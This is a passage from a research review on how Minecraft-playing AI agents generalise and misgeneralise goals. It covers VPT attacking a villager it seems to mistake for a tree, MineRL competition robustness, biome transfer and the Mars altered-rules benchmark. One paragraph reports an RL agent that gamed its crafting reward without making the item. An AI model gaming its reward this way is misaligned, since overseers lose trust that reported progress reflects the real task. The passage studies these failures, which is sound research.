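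Several observations support the explanation that VPT mistakes the villager for a tree trunk. When Jucys and colleagues visualised one of VPT's image-processing layers, they saw no clear boundary between the villager and the tree. They also made saliency maps, which estimate how strongly each part of a picture affects the network's output. From a distance, VPT seemed to respond more to a tree's foliage than to its trunk, so real leaves could lead it to mistake a villager for a trunk. When a real tree and a villager-tree were both in view, the real tree had slightly more influence on the output.

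The researchers also triggered the attack without any object present. They recorded the activity of an early layer while VPT faced a tree, subtracted the layer's activity in an empty field, and added three times the difference back into the network during play. The agent kept punching the air with no tree nearby. When they reversed the sign, it did not punch a tree directly in front of it. Punching thus seems to depend on an internal signal that normally accompanies trees, and the villager-tree may well trigger the same signal. The added activity disrupted more than punching, because the agent could no longer complete tasks it had managed before.

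The agent's behaviour after the attack fits either a habit or a goal. In one episode, VPT punched the villager for a few seconds, then looked up and chopped the real logs above. An ordinary log breaks after three seconds, so the agent may have been following its usual routine, or it may have responded to the absence of a log. In another episode, it opened its inventory after the attack, as it normally does after chopping a tree, and the inventory was empty. A person might do this to check for wood, but it could equally be the next step in a practised series. A second attack on the same villager would suggest habit, because an agent that wanted wood and could learn from the empty inventory should go elsewhere.

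*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that an agent's apparent preference can result from how it perceives objects. Agents in a maze game had appeared to prefer goal objects of a certain colour to those of a certain shape. After training more than 1,000 agents, the experimenters found that this was because the agents detected the goal object through a single colour channel of the image. The apparent preference could also change with the random seed used in training. VPT could be tested similarly by changing the colour of the villager's clothes or putting a brown block that yields no wood under the leaves.

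The villager dies under either diagnosis, but the remedy would differ. More varied images might correct a mistake of perception, while a wrong goal would require changing what training rewards. VPT's reward function counted only items and deducted nothing for hitting a villager, so reinforcement learning did little to train it to distinguish villagers from trunks.

### Chance, and a filter on attacks

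To show how much chance affects VPT's behaviour, Jucys and colleagues placed villagers under leaves at equal distances to the agent's left and right, then ran the same scene about 100 times. VPT went to each side about half the time. In several runs it ignored both villagers and ran to some trees further away, and once it turned around and walked off.

Random choice explains the runs to the distant trees just as well as the idea that VPT sometimes recognised the villagers for what they were. In a scene like this, the network might give a 40% probability to turning left, 40% to turning right and 20% to keeping the camera still. A few early movements then determine what is in view, and the policy responds to that, so a single surprising run is poor evidence about VPT's goals.

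When a tree is directly in front of VPT, its probability of attacking is much higher, often above 99.99%. In a preliminary experiment, Jucys and colleagues therefore blocked every attack to which the network gave a probability below 99%. The agent stopped swinging at the air as it ran and no longer attacked the villager-tree. It looked at a real tree for a moment, chopped it carefully, made a wooden pickaxe and collected its crafting table, but then got stuck trying to dig down through the grass.

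The filter worked in the villager case only because the network was less sure about attacking the villager than about attacking a real tree, which is further evidence that VPT did not treat the two as identical. The filter also blocked useful attacks, because the network's confidence is a poor guide to whether an attack is harmful. Minecraft discards progress on a block when the player releases the attack button, so even occasional blocking could stop the agent from ever breaking through the ground.

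The filter also effectively changed the game's rules by accident, since some of the actions VPT chose no longer worked. VPT's continued digging looks like habit, but it had no information about the filter, so it could equally have been relying on rules that no longer held, like the planner with an outdated recipe.

### From one agent to 140

Jucys and colleagues compare themselves to a behavioural biology lab with a single rat, because they studied only one checkpoint (one saved set of weights). Baker and colleagues had trained each of their models only once. Agents that differ only in their random seed can perform equally well in training and still behave differently in unfamiliar situations, so a VPT trained with a different seed might have left the villager alone. Jucys and colleagues also present several of their behavioural tests as anecdotes rather than proof of any mechanism.

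They tested another agent, Steve-1, only briefly. When they told it to "chop trees" in a village, it ran to a house and spent several minutes destroying it. This resembles the attack on the villager but may have a different cause. Village houses often contain real logs, so Steve-1 may have recognised the wood correctly and collected it from a place nobody intended.

*MultiSTEVE-1s* (2026) fine-tuned VPT 140 times with the Steve-1 training procedure, keeping the settings fixed and varying only the randomness, to see how much the resulting agents would differ. They were similarly capable on ordinary tasks, but in one test of villager killing, one agent killed the villager less than 5% of the time and another nearly 50%. Some of the training runs initially differed only in the least significant bit of a single weight, the smallest change a computer can make to a stored number. The agents from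 these runs behaved almost as differently from each other as agents whose starting weights and data order had varied freely.

The 30% that Jucys and colleagues measured is therefore best read as a result for one set of weights. The 140 agents shared a training method and had similar skills, so neither their training objective nor their performance in the ordinary game could have predicted which would kill villagers often. All 140 also started from the same pretrained VPT, so agents trained separately from the start might vary even more.

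VPT's behavior can also depend on which model reinforcement learning starts from. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that when reinforcement learning started from the model trained on general gameplay videos, the agent found a way to earn a crafting reward without making the item. This did not happen when the starting model had first been trained further on videos of the early game. The extra training may have kept the second agent crafting items as its designers intended, in which case habit partly made up for a poorly specified reward.

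Steve-1 allows a more direct test of the influence of habit, because an experimenter can change the goal it is given while keeping the scene the same. In *STEVE-1*, Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues (2023) cut recorded play into segments and labelled each one with a numerical summary of its final images. They then trained VPT to predict the player's actions from this summary and the frames so far, so that it would learn which actions lead to which results. A second model translates written instructions into the same kind of summary.

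Even after this training, the policy often failed to follow its instruction and fell back on its earlier behaviour. Lifshitz and colleagues' remedy was to run the network twice at each step, once with the goal and once without, and to combine the two sets of scores:

$$\text{score}=(1+\lambda)\,f(\text{frames},\text{goal})-\lambda\,f(\text{frames})$$

The second term represents what the policy would do with no instruction, and a larger λ subtracts more of it. Suppose that, without an instruction, Steve-1 is 20 times as likely to chop a tree as to dig, and that an instruction to dig reduces this to twice as likely. The instruction has a large effect, but the agent still usually chops. The scores are logarithms of relative probabilities, so with λ = 1 the odds of digging over chopping become (1/2)² ÷ (1/20), or five to one.

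Lifshitz and colleagues found that this correction significantly improved performance. An instruction can therefore influence the policy without controlling it, and a test that records only the final action would not detect that influence. For Steve-1, an experimenter could measure it by holding the frames fixed, changing the instruction and comparing the action probabilities. The original VPT takes no instructions, so an experimenter has to change the scene and infer what influences the policy from how it responds.

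## Changed textures and scrambled controls in the MineRL competitions

Jucys and colleagues tested VPT with Minecraft's ordinary textures and controls. The organisers of the MineRL Diamond competitions had already changed both. Their three contests, held alongside the machine-learning conference NeurIPS between 2019 and 2021, were probably the most systematic early use of an altered Minecraft.

The task was to get a diamond within 15 minutes of game time, starting with nothing in a random world. The agent received a 64-by-64-pixel image and a count of its items, and it crafted with ready-made actions, as DreamerV3 does. It earned points the first time it obtained each item. In 2020 and 2021, the points ranged from 1 for a log to 256 for an iron pickaxe and 1,024 for the diamond. Points added up over an episode, so one that ended with the first cobblestone was worth 35 points, and one that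 ended with an iron pickaxe was worth 547. A team's score was its average over 100 or more episodes, so a few lucky episodes could raise it considerably.

The main contests limited each agent to 8 million environment samples, one per tick. That is about 110 hours of play, or 450 full-length episodes. To make up for this, the organisers supplied 60 million frames of recorded human play.

### A new texture pack for the 2019 final

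*Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2020) describes a competition with two rounds. In Round 1, teams trained their own agents and submitted them. In Round 2, they submitted only their training code. The organisers deleted any file larger than 4 MB to prevent teams from including a trained network, then trained each entry from random weights for six days in a game with altered actions and a texture pack that no competitor had seen. Teams had a different pack to practise on.

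The organisers wanted results that others could reproduce and wanted to stop competitors from writing strategies by hand, as Houghton, Milani and colleagues (2020) explain in *Guaranteeing Reproducibility in Deep Learning Competitions*. A script that walks towards brown pixels, for example, stops finding trees when the bark turns blue. The human demonstrations had to change as well. The organisers had recorded players' game data rather than just video, so they could replay the same sessions with new textures. The retrained agents learned from demonstrations that looked like the test game.

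Of the six teams in the published top nine of both rounds, three scored higher in Round 2 and three scored lower. The eventual winner, CDS, rose from 29.62 to 61.61, while CraftRL fell from 33.15 to 23.81. These differences do not measure the effect of the textures, because teams could improve their code between rounds and the organisers gave each finalist $1,500 of computing credit to do so.

Chance also played a large part. *Playing Minecraft with Behavioural Cloning* (Kanervisto, Karttunen and Hautamäki, 2020) describes an entry that imitated human players and scored 21.7 in Round 1 and 17.9 in Round 2. In later experiments, stopping an agent's training at a different moment could raise its average score from 9.5 to 13.1, a larger relative change than the drop between rounds. The team also randomly altered the colours, brightness and noise of the training images to prepare their agent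 for visual variety. Strong alterations reduced the score to 6.0, and only changes barely visible to people helped.

The new textures did little to prevent hand-engineering of the controls, because changing the colour of planks does not change what the "craft planks" action does. All of the top nine teams simplified the list of actions, for example by removing those that human experts almost never used. Competitors had a strong incentive to hand-engineer more. When Kanervisto, Karttunen and Hautamäki added hand-written crafting rules to three of their agents after the contest, the scores rose by 30%, 37% and 92%.

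### Hiding what the actions meant

For the 2020 contest, the organisers hid the meaning of actions and inventory items in both rounds. Guss, Milani and colleagues (2021), in *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions*, describe the method. They trained an encoder *g*, a network that turns an action such as "craft planks" into 64 numbers, together with a decoder *f* that turns the numbers back into the action. The agent chose 64 numbers, and the decoder told the game what to do. A similar pair of networks encoded the inventory, so the agent saw 64 unlabelled numbers instead of "three logs". The networks learned by minimising

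$$L=\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[d(f(g(y)),y)+H(g(y),Z)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[H(f(z),X)\big]$$

Here *X* is the set of original actions or inventories, and *Z* is the set of permitted codes, in which each number lies between −1 and 1. The term *d* penalises the networks if encoding and then decoding an action *y* changes it. The penalty *H* is zero inside the permitted set and grows outside it, so the first *H* keeps the codes within range. The second *H* ensures that a randomly chosen code *z* decodes to a valid action.

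In the final, the organisers again trained the submitted code from scratch, but this time they remapped the textures, randomised the effects of actions and changed the game's dynamics. *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (Guss, Ynocente Castro and colleagues, 2021), the published plan for the contest, explains that actions would be encoded differently in this round. Numbers that had meant "attack" could then mean something else, so a script that relied on them would fail. The demonstrations would use the new encoding too, so a learning method could work it out from them.

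Neither the plan nor the results report specifies which dynamics changed. The plan mentions only "minor game state changes" in the material for Round 1, so there is no reason to assume that any recipe changed. The image was not encoded, which Guss and colleagues list as a limitation.

Several teams handled the encoded actions by using K-means, a method that sorts points into groups, to reduce the actions in the human demonstrations to between 60 and 150 typical ones. Their agents then chose from this list. The team NoActionWasted had failed when it trained directly on the encoded actions. It also found that using too few groups left out rare but necessary actions.

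Mao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *SEIHAI*, went further by picking out the demonstrated actions that changed the inventory code. This identified many of the useful actions without needing their names. Their hierarchical agent had five specialised parts, for tasks such as chopping trees and digging stone, and a scheduler that chose between them. The rules banned hand-written switching, so the scheduler learned from human play. To make a stone pickaxe and a furnace, the agent chose at random from a short list of crafting actions until something worked. Mao and colleagues found this quite effective, so an agent can evidently craft an item under scrambled controls without knowing its recipe.

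The five parts also followed the ordinary technology tree, from wood through stone to iron. The encoding hid the item names, but competitors still knew the order in which Minecraft players need the items and could build it into their methods. If the organisers had changed that order, this division of the task could have become a handicap.

Mao and colleagues' team scored 19.84 in Round 1 and 39.55 in the final. It originally came second, but the organisers later disqualified the first-placed team, which had scored 72.51, for breaking the rules. The average of the top nine rose from 8.13 in Round 1 to 16.42 in the final, mostly because of the disqualified entry, without which the final average is about 8.4.

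### The same contest with and without restrictions

In 2021 the organisers kept the encoded controls and retraining for a "research" track and added an "intro" track that allowed hand-written behaviour. *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* (Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues, 2022) mentions unseen worlds and changed dynamics in the research final, but not new textures. The table shows what the organisers report for each contest and the best score that still stands.

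| Contest | Round 1 | Final round | Best score in Round 1 | Best score in final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | finished agents, readable controls | retraining with new textures and altered actions | 48.42 | 61.61 |
| 2020 | finished agents, encoded controls and inventory | retraining with new textures, action effects and dynamics | 19.84 | 39.55 |
| 2021, research | finished agents, encoded controls and inventory | retraining with new worlds and dynamics | 68.12 | 76.97 |
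| 2021, intro | finished agents, readable controls, new worlds | none | 645.55 | – |

Team X3 entered both 2021 tracks. Its intro entry used hand-written rules for every stage except chopping trees, and scored 442.38. Its research entry had to learn its behaviour and scored only 76.97, but still won. The intro entry recognised certain blocks by their colour. A new texture pack might well have broken the rules that relied on colour, but the intro track tested agents only in new worlds.

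The winner of the intro track, WinOrGoHome, found diamonds in 21 of 100 episodes, the first in any MineRL contest to do so reliably. It scored 645.55 in the intro track and 22.97 in the research track. Hand-engineering explains only part of this gap, because the team not only designed 20 actions and added extra rewards but also trained its agent on 2.5 billion frames, about 300 times the research track's limit.

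### What retraining leaves untested

The MineRL finals measured learning methods, because submissions were retrained. When Guss and colleagues describe the successful submissions as robust, they mean that the training code worked again in a changed game.

Suppose the new texture pack makes bark blue. In the retraining test, the demonstrators chop blue trees, and the new policy learns that blue trunks yield logs. It has never seen a brown trunk, so it has nothing to unlearn. A learning method could do well on this test even if each policy it produced recognised trees by a single shade and failed when that shade changed. Similarly, each new policy could learn the changed controls from scratch.

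The organisers had both the finished agents from Round 1 of the 2019 contest and the textures. They could have run a frozen test by changing only the texture pack, but they did not report one.

### Finished agents in unfamiliar scenes

No one appears to have published a test of how VPT, Steve-1 or a later Minecraft policy performs with a different texture pack without retraining. Lifshitz and colleagues found that Steve-1, when instructed to collect dirt, gathered 75 times as much as a version of VPT that received no instructions, but they tested both in the ordinary game. VPT attacked a villager that it seemed to mistake for a tree, which suggests that its perception is fragile, but that test changed the objects in the scene, not their textures.

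The closest Minecraft test of agents without further training comes from *MineDojo* (2022), which introduced a set of tasks and MineCLIP, a model trained on Minecraft videos and their transcripts. The researchers trained agents that used MineCLIP to process images, then tested them in 27 combinations of unfamiliar weather, lighting and terrain. A comparison agent used CLIP, a similar model not trained on these videos.

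| Task | MineCLIP agent, familiar → new scenes | CLIP agent, familiar → new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 64.5% → 64.8% | 90.0% → 29.2% |
| Hunt a cow | 83.5% → 55.9% | 72.7% → 16.7% |
| Fight a spider | 80.5% → 62.1% | 79.5% → 54.2% |
| Fight a zombie | 47.3% → 39.9% | 50.2% → 30.8% |

The MineCLIP agents' performance dropped less in every task, but the reason is uncertain. They trained with reinforcement learning, while the comparison agents trained with imitation learning. New terrain changes the route to a cow as well as what the agent sees, so the drops do not measure visual robustness alone. Results also varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 37 percentage points for milking in familiar scenes.

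Stanić, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Generalize with Object-centric Agents in the Open World Survival Game*, came closer to testing texture alone. They used Crafter, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft, and created four differently coloured versions of trees, cows, stones and other common objects. In the hardest condition, agents trained with only one version of each object and were tested with only the other three. Standard agents failed to generalise, while agents designed to pick out separate objects in the image did better.

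*Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Generalizable Spatial Intelligence in Visuomotor Agents* (2025) also reports transferring a Minecraft-trained policy to two other virtual environments and a wheeled robot. The robot sometimes hit obstacles and often failed to approach distant targets, which the experimenters attributed partly to unfamiliar textures. The robot's body and surroundings were also new to the policy, so this explanation remains untested.

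Work from 2026 in other environments clarifies what a frozen texture test would measure. Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026), in *KAGE-Bench*, consider a policy that reacts only to the current image. If *O* gives the probability of each image *o* in state *s* under a visual style *ξ*, then the policy's behaviour in that state is

$$\pi_\xi(a\mid s)=\sum_o \pi(a\mid o)\,O_\xi(o\mid s)$$

Changing the textures can change what the policy does in a given state, even though its weights, and so π(*a*|*o*), stay the same. For example, the policy might attack an oak with brown bark 99% of the time but the same oak with blue bark only 20% of the time. The game's rules and rewards have not changed, so any loss of performance must come from how the policy responds to the new images.

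Failure on a texture test would suggest a perception problem, which is a kind of capability failure, and would be weak evidence about the agent's goals. Success would not show whether the agent was pursuing a goal or repeating a habit, because its old actions would still produce the same outcomes. A texture test is more useful as a control condition alongside a recipe test.

An experimenter would also need to vary the textures one at a time. Srivastava, Sathish and Rao (2026), in *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content*, trained agents to find objects in simulated houses, then changed the appearance while keeping the layout and starting positions fixed. Changing the look of the walls, floors and ceilings reduced average success from 94% to 66%, but success fell from 96% to 87% in one house and from 90% to 32% in another. For one standard type of agent,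 replacing only the object it had to find reduced success from 94% to 58%, even though this barely altered the image's overall colours. In Minecraft, changing the look of diamond ore might similarly reduce success more than changing the look of the whole landscape.

Experimenters should record partial progress too. In Cherepanov and colleagues' platform game, colour and lighting filters reduced the share of levels agents completed from 83% to 11%, but the distance they travelled fell by only about 12%. That distance is weak evidence that the agents were still trying to reach the end, because a policy that always pressed "right" and "jump" completed 59% of levels in the ordinary game.

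## New biomes and unfamiliar starting conditions

A new biome changes how the world looks, as a new texture pack does, but it also changes the terrain, the distances between things and the animals nearby. The recipes and the effects of tools stay the same, so biome tests mostly measure whether an agent can find a new way to achieve a familiar outcome.

Minecraft generates a different world for almost every game, so a new map alone does not make a start unfamiliar. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026), the language-model agents also started in a randomly generated world. To test an agent on an unfamiliar start, an experimenter has to know which starts its training covered. That is hard to establish for a policy trained on thousands of hours of web video, which probably show every common biome.

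### From Plains to a flattened world

Cai, Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by producing their own training data, and their paper, *Open-World Multi-Task Control Through Goal-Aware Representation Learning and Adaptive Horizon Prediction* (2023), contains the clearest biome test so far. They ran VPT in the Plains biome and kept the episodes in which it happened to chop oak wood or kill a sheep, a cow or a pig. They labelled each episode with what VPT had done, then trained a new policy to imitate the episodes with the label as an extra input. This goal-conditioned policy, π(*a*|*s*,*g*), chooses an action *a* from the state *s* and a goal *g*. In a field with a tree and a sheep, it should chop the tree or kill the sheep depending on the goal.

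In early versions the policy tended to neglect the goal, so Cai and colleagues fed it into several layers of the network that processes the image:

$$x^{(l+1)}=\sigma\big(\hat g^{(l)}\big)\odot \hat x^{(l)}+x^{(l)}$$

Here *x*⁽ˡ⁾ is the set of image features that enters layer *l*, and *x̂*⁽ˡ⁾ is what the layer computes from them. The network converts the goal into one number per feature channel, *ĝ*⁽ˡ⁾, and σ maps each number to between 0 and 1. The symbol ⊙ multiplies each channel by its own number. If the goal is a sheep, the network can strengthen channels that respond to wool and weaken those that respond to bark. A second module estimates how many steps remain until the goal is reached, and the policy takes this estimate as another input.

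With both additions, the agent completed its assigned task in 55% of Plains episodes on average. When Cai and colleagues removed the goal from the input, the average fell to 25%. The agent then chopped wood in 44% of episodes, killed a sheep in about 24%, a cow in about 24%, and a pig in 11%. They suggest that it chopped wood most often because trees are more common than animals. The results without a goal roughly measure how often the scenery alone triggers each behavior, and the higher average with a goal shows that the goal also influenced the agent.

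For the biome test, Cai and colleagues had an agent trained only on Plains data hunt sheep, cows and pigs, without further training, in what they call the Flat biome, a flattened world full of wandering animals. Some of these animals, including wolves and mushroom cows, had not appeared in its training. For comparison, they also tested an agent trained in Flat.

| Agent | Success in Flat | Precision in Flat |
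|---|---|---|
| trained in Flat | 63% | 49% |
| trained in Plains | 58% | 83% |

An agent succeeds if it completes the assigned goal before time runs out. Precision is the share of its completed goals that were the assigned one. If an agent is told to hunt a sheep and kills one sheep and one cow, it succeeds, but its precision is 50%.

The Plains agent's average success rate was about 92% of that of the agent trained in Flat. It succeeded less often with two of the three animals (67% against 72%, and 47% against 60%) and slightly more often with the third (60% against 57%). The five-point gap between the averages could easily be chance, since the averages in Cai and colleagues' main experiments have margins of up to nine points.

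The difference in precision is much larger, but it may reflect which animals each agent was trained to attack rather than a better understanding of instructions by the Plains agent. The Flat agent had practised attacking about ten kinds of animal, including wolves, llamas and polar bears, while the Plains agent had practised on only three. The Plains agent may have ignored wolves because it had never been trained to attack them. A fairer comparison would use an agent trained in Flat on only sheep, cows and pigs. That agent might also have a higher success rate, because its training would be divided among fewer tasks.

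The 83% is still informative without the comparison. The Plains agent had practised killing all three animals, so if they were equally common and it ignored the instruction, only about a third of its kills would be of the right kind. The instruction clearly still affected its choice of target in the new surroundings. However, an instruction can be part of what triggers a habit, and a policy that had learned "when told *sheep*, attack white woolly shapes" would do just as well.

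Flat is also fairly easy for a Plains agent because both are open ground. Cai and colleagues note that trees and other obstacles block the view in the Forest biome. Moving the agent from Plains to Forest would be a harder test of its flexibility.

### When the biome gives the goal away

Another experiment by Cai and colleagues shows that an agent can use the biome as a cue to which task it should do. They trained standard goal-conditioned policies to collect logs and hunt sheep under two conditions. In one, both tasks took place on ordinary plains. In the other, the log task stayed on the plains while every sheep hunt started on snowy plains, where the terrain is similar but the ground is white. The policies trained with two biomes performed considerably better.

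With two biomes, the policy could succeed without using its stated goal, even though the tasks had hardly become easier. It could tell what to do from the colour of the ground, and it needed only one kind of behaviour in each biome.

Cai and colleagues ran this experiment to show why ordinary plains are a hard place to learn several tasks. It would also be a good starting point for a test of goals and habits. After training, an experimenter could reverse the pairing by telling the agent to collect logs in the snow, with trees and sheep in view. An agent that follows its instructions would go to a tree, while one that had learned to hunt whenever it sees snow would attack a sheep. Because the agent can do both tasks, an attack on the sheep would be hard to explain as a capability failure. It would resemble the CoinRun agents running past the coin, with snow in place of the end of the level.

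Training an agent in many biomes helps only if the biome does not predict the task. If the training data contain wood-chopping mainly in forests and sheep-hunting mainly on plains, the policy may learn to rely on those associations, and a test that preserves them will not expose the problem.

### One task under many conditions

Cai and colleagues changed the biome once, whereas Zheng and colleagues, in the 2025 version of MCU, vary the conditions of every task automatically. They define a task only by its goal, such as "mine stone", so the agent may have to do it with a wooden pickaxe or on a rainy day. GPT-4o writes the commands that set the biome, the weather, the player's condition and inventory, and the creatures nearby. In one version of the sheep hunt, the player has a diamond sword and golden apples, and a sheep stands five blocks away. In another, the player has a wooden sword, the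 sheep is eight blocks away and a wolf is nearby.

Some of the set-ups that GPT-4o writes are impossible, such as a sheep hunt that supplies only cows. Zheng and colleagues therefore have GPT-4o check its own work. They then run the commands in the game and return any errors to it for correction. They also tell it to supply more materials than a recipe needs, because it makes mistakes with quantities. Running the commands shows that the game accepts them, but not that a player could finish the task, so checking solvability still depends largely on GPT-4o's judgement. Having people complete a sample of the set-ups would be a stronger check.

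To measure how a policy performs as conditions get harder, Zheng and colleagues tested GROOT, a Minecraft agent that receives a video of a task as its instruction. They used six tasks, each with a simple and a hard version, and ran each version ten times. GPT-4o scored the agent's progress from 0 to 1, based on one frame in every 30.

| Task | Simple | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep in a bed | 0.85 | 0.50 |
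| Fight skeletons | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| Build a Nether portal | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Carve a pumpkin | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Make a cake | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Mine iron ore | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.36 |

Sleeping in a bed requires only finding the bed and right-clicking it. In the simple version, where GROOT scored high, the bed stood directly in front of the agent on an empty plain. In the hard version, the agent and the bed were inside a house, and GROOT sometimes clicked on a chest or walked out of the door. Zheng and colleagues conclude that it had not learned the skill robustly. A habit of right-clicking whatever is straight ahead would explain both the high score on the plain and the clicks on the chest. GROOT could also have failed to tell a bed from a chest in a cluttered room, which would be weak evidence about its goals. An experimenter could distinguish between these explanations by putting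 the chest beside the bed on the empty plain, where both are easy to see.

With only ten runs per condition, chance can noticeably shift the average scores. If the standard deviation across runs is about 0.3, the difference between two ten-run averages has a standard error of about 0.13, and only the drops for the bed and the skeletons are large relative to that error. The skeleton-fighting score fell by nearly half, although Zheng and colleagues describe performance on that task as relatively stable. Automatic scoring adds some error too, though its task-progress scores correlate fairly well with human ratings (0.78).

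In MCU, a mining task can begin with the ore and the right tool supplied, so the agent doesn't have to prepare. Surprisingly, the version of VPT trained with reinforcement learning to get diamonds scored only 0.15 on mining diamond ore and 0.05 on mining iron ore, but 0.50 when it had to get a diamond from scratch. In the ordinary game, this kind of policy makes an iron pickaxe in most episodes, which requires mining iron ore.

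VPT seems able to reach the ore by its usual route but not to benefit from starting closer to it. That would be consistent with habit, since an agent seeking iron should do better with a shorter path. But VPT had no instruction to get ore, and it might have gone for wood first, as it did in one of its two runs with a tree and a diamond. Scores for the long task also include partial credit for early steps such as making a pickaxe. Recordings of VPT's first minute with the ore in view would be more useful than the scores. They would also add to the evidence from the episodes in which Jucys and colleagues gave VPT logs at the start.

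### A future video frame as the goal

Cai and colleagues' agent could pursue only the few goals they had labelled. *A General Goal-Conditioned Minecraft Model*, published in July 2026 by the robotics company Pantograph, describes Pan, a 4-billion-parameter model that takes a picture as its goal. Given a picture of a small tower or a village, Pan tries to bring about a similar scene.

Its training relies on hindsight relabelling, which treats whatever happened later in a recording as the goal of what came before. If a player tries to cross a ravine but falls in and ends up beside an underground pool, the recording can be used as an example of how to reach the pool, with a picture of the pool as the goal. Cai and colleagues did something similar when they labelled VPT's episodes by their results, as did Steve-1. Pantograph applies the idea to ordinary video, so nobody has to write a list of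 tasks or a reward for each.

From such video, a model can learn to estimate roughly how likely a goal picture *g* is to appear later, given the present state *s*:

$$V(s,g)\approx P(g\text{ appears later}\mid s)$$

If players who turn left at a river reach the village in the picture 60% of the time, and those who turn right reach it 20% of the time, the agent should turn left. With good estimates of these probabilities, the agent can choose one step at a time instead of planning the whole route. The videos do not record which keys the players pressed, so Pantograph uses a smaller dataset with recorded actions to teach the model how to act.

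Pantograph reports that Pan can fight monsters, search for particular objects, build structures on command and get through difficult platforming courses, and that it generalizes to "quite diverse environments that it has never seen before". Alex, one of the company's founders, explained in an online discussion that the team built its test environments after training, while "trying to find interesting things it can do", so the model cannot have practised in them. But because the team was looking for interesting successes, these tests show what Pan can do at its best and are a poor guide to how often it fails. Alex also described Pan as much less consistent than the conventional programs that control game characters, and thought the current model probably could not handle custom menus or other unusual tasks.

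It is also unclear how unfamiliar the environments were. Pan trained on about 500,000 hours of Minecraft video, roughly seven times as much as VPT, and the founder says this included many modified versions of the game. A specially built obstacle course can be new to Pan even if its biome, blocks and hazards are all familiar. Cai and colleagues tested far fewer skills, but they report that their agent had trained only on Plains.

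Another biome test uses a picture as the goal. If an experimenter starts Pan in a desert and gives it a picture of a tower on grassland, it might build a tower on the sand, or it might walk away in search of grass. Either would be a reasonable reading of the picture, so the experimenter should choose a picture with little background or, if the model can accept more than one picture, show Pan several towers in different biomes. Otherwise, a preference for grass could look like the pursuit of a wrong goal when the instruction was unclear.

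### New routes under the old rules

Success in a new biome is evidence of flexibility, because it rules out a memorised series of movements and a strong dependence on the old scenery. As with new textures, though, it doesn't show whether the agent has a goal or only a set of habits that generalise well. An agent could hunt sheep almost anywhere with three rules: turn until a sheep is in view, walk towards it, and hit it when it is close. Its key presses would differ in every world, but it would not need to represent what killing the sheep achieves.

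A change of route is more revealing if it makes the practised response counterproductive, as a leftward detour would in CoinRun. In Minecraft, an experimenter could put the sheep behind a long fence with a gap at one end. The agent could still succeed by using a learned routine for getting round obstacles, so the experimenter could also give it all the mutton and wool it could need and check whether it still makes the detour.

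Failure in a new biome is harder to interpret, because the trees or animals that the task requires may be missing or too far away to reach in time. In Cai and colleagues' Plains and Flat tests, an episode lasted at most 600 steps. If each step is one tick, a player has 30 seconds and can walk about 130 blocks. An agent that starts 150 blocks from the nearest sheep therefore can't reach it by walking before the episode ends.

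Agents tested in the biome where they trained can still score very differently from one biome to another. Cai and colleagues' method reached an average success rate of 55% in Plains and 57% in Flat, but 30% in Forest. The Forest agent had thirteen tasks to learn and half as much time per episode, so its lower score is weak evidence about the effect of the biome. It is therefore useful to compare a transferred agent with one trained in the new biome, which shows roughly what is achievable there. Human players under the same time limit could serve the same purpose.

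An experimenter can also separate the effects of distance and appearance by testing a wood-collecting task in four starting scenes: a tree ten blocks away on grass, a tree ten blocks away on sand, and the same two scenes with the tree a hundred blocks away. If the agent succeeds less often on sand at both distances, the unfamiliar scenery is probably interfering with perception. If it succeeds less often only when the tree is far away, on both surfaces, it has trouble exploring. An agent that fails only when the tree is far away on sand may search well in familiar terrain but not know where to look in a desert, and a person new to Minecraft could have the same difficulty.

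## Mars: a simplified Minecraft with rules that defy common sense

A new biome doesn't change the recipes, so an agent can still succeed with what it already knows about the game. In Mars, a 2024 benchmark, that knowledge is often wrong. A tree may yield stone, a cow may shoot arrows and a crafting table may require two diamonds. Mars is built on Crafter, the two-dimensional game in which Stanić and colleagues tested recoloured trees and cows.

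*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Danijar Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a simplified Minecraft for research. Each game generates a new map of 64 by 64 squares with forests, lakes, mountains and caves. The agent sees the nine-by-seven squares around it, its inventory, and its levels of health, food, drink and energy, then picks one of 17 actions. One action, "do", mines the block, attacks the creature or drinks the water in front of the agent. Another makes a wooden pickaxe if the agent has wood and is near a table.

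Crafter has 22 achievements, such as drinking water, killing a zombie and collecting a diamond. An agent earns a reward of 1 the first time it unlocks each achievement in an episode. It also gains 0.1 for each health point it recovers and loses 0.1 for each one it loses. It starts with nine health points, so an agent that dies without unlocking any achievements ends with a total reward of −0.9.

### Diamonds from stone, wood from grass

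*Mars* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2024) alters three groups of rules. Terrain changes affect where things are found and what happens when an agent walks on them. Coal may appear beside grass instead of stone, lava may be harmless, and in one world stepping into water is fatal. Survival changes affect creatures, food and drink. Cows may attack, zombies may shoot, and in one world the agent cannot eat cows but can restore its food and health by eating zombies.

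Changing task dependencies rearranges the technology tree. The table compares ordinary Crafter with the world in which Tang and colleagues changed only these dependencies.

| Block | Ordinary Crafter | Changed dependencies |
|---|---|---|
| grass | by hand, sometimes a sapling | by hand, wood |
| tree | by hand, wood | with an iron pickaxe, stone |
| stone | with a wooden pickaxe, stone | by hand, a diamond |
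| coal | with a wooden pickaxe, coal | with a wooden pickaxe, iron |
| iron | with a stone pickaxe, iron | with a stone pickaxe, sometimes a sapling |
| diamond | with an iron pickaxe, a diamond | by hand, coal |

In this world, a table requires two diamonds instead of two pieces of wood, and a furnace requires four pieces of iron instead of four of stone. A player who knows the rules can collect a diamond by hitting a stone once, but needs an iron pickaxe before collecting any stone. Tools keep their ordinary ingredients because Tang and colleagues assumed that an item's name reflects its material, so Mars cannot have a wooden pickaxe made with dirt. However, making a tool may require a nearby furnace where a table would ordinarily be enough.

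### Keeping the worlds solvable

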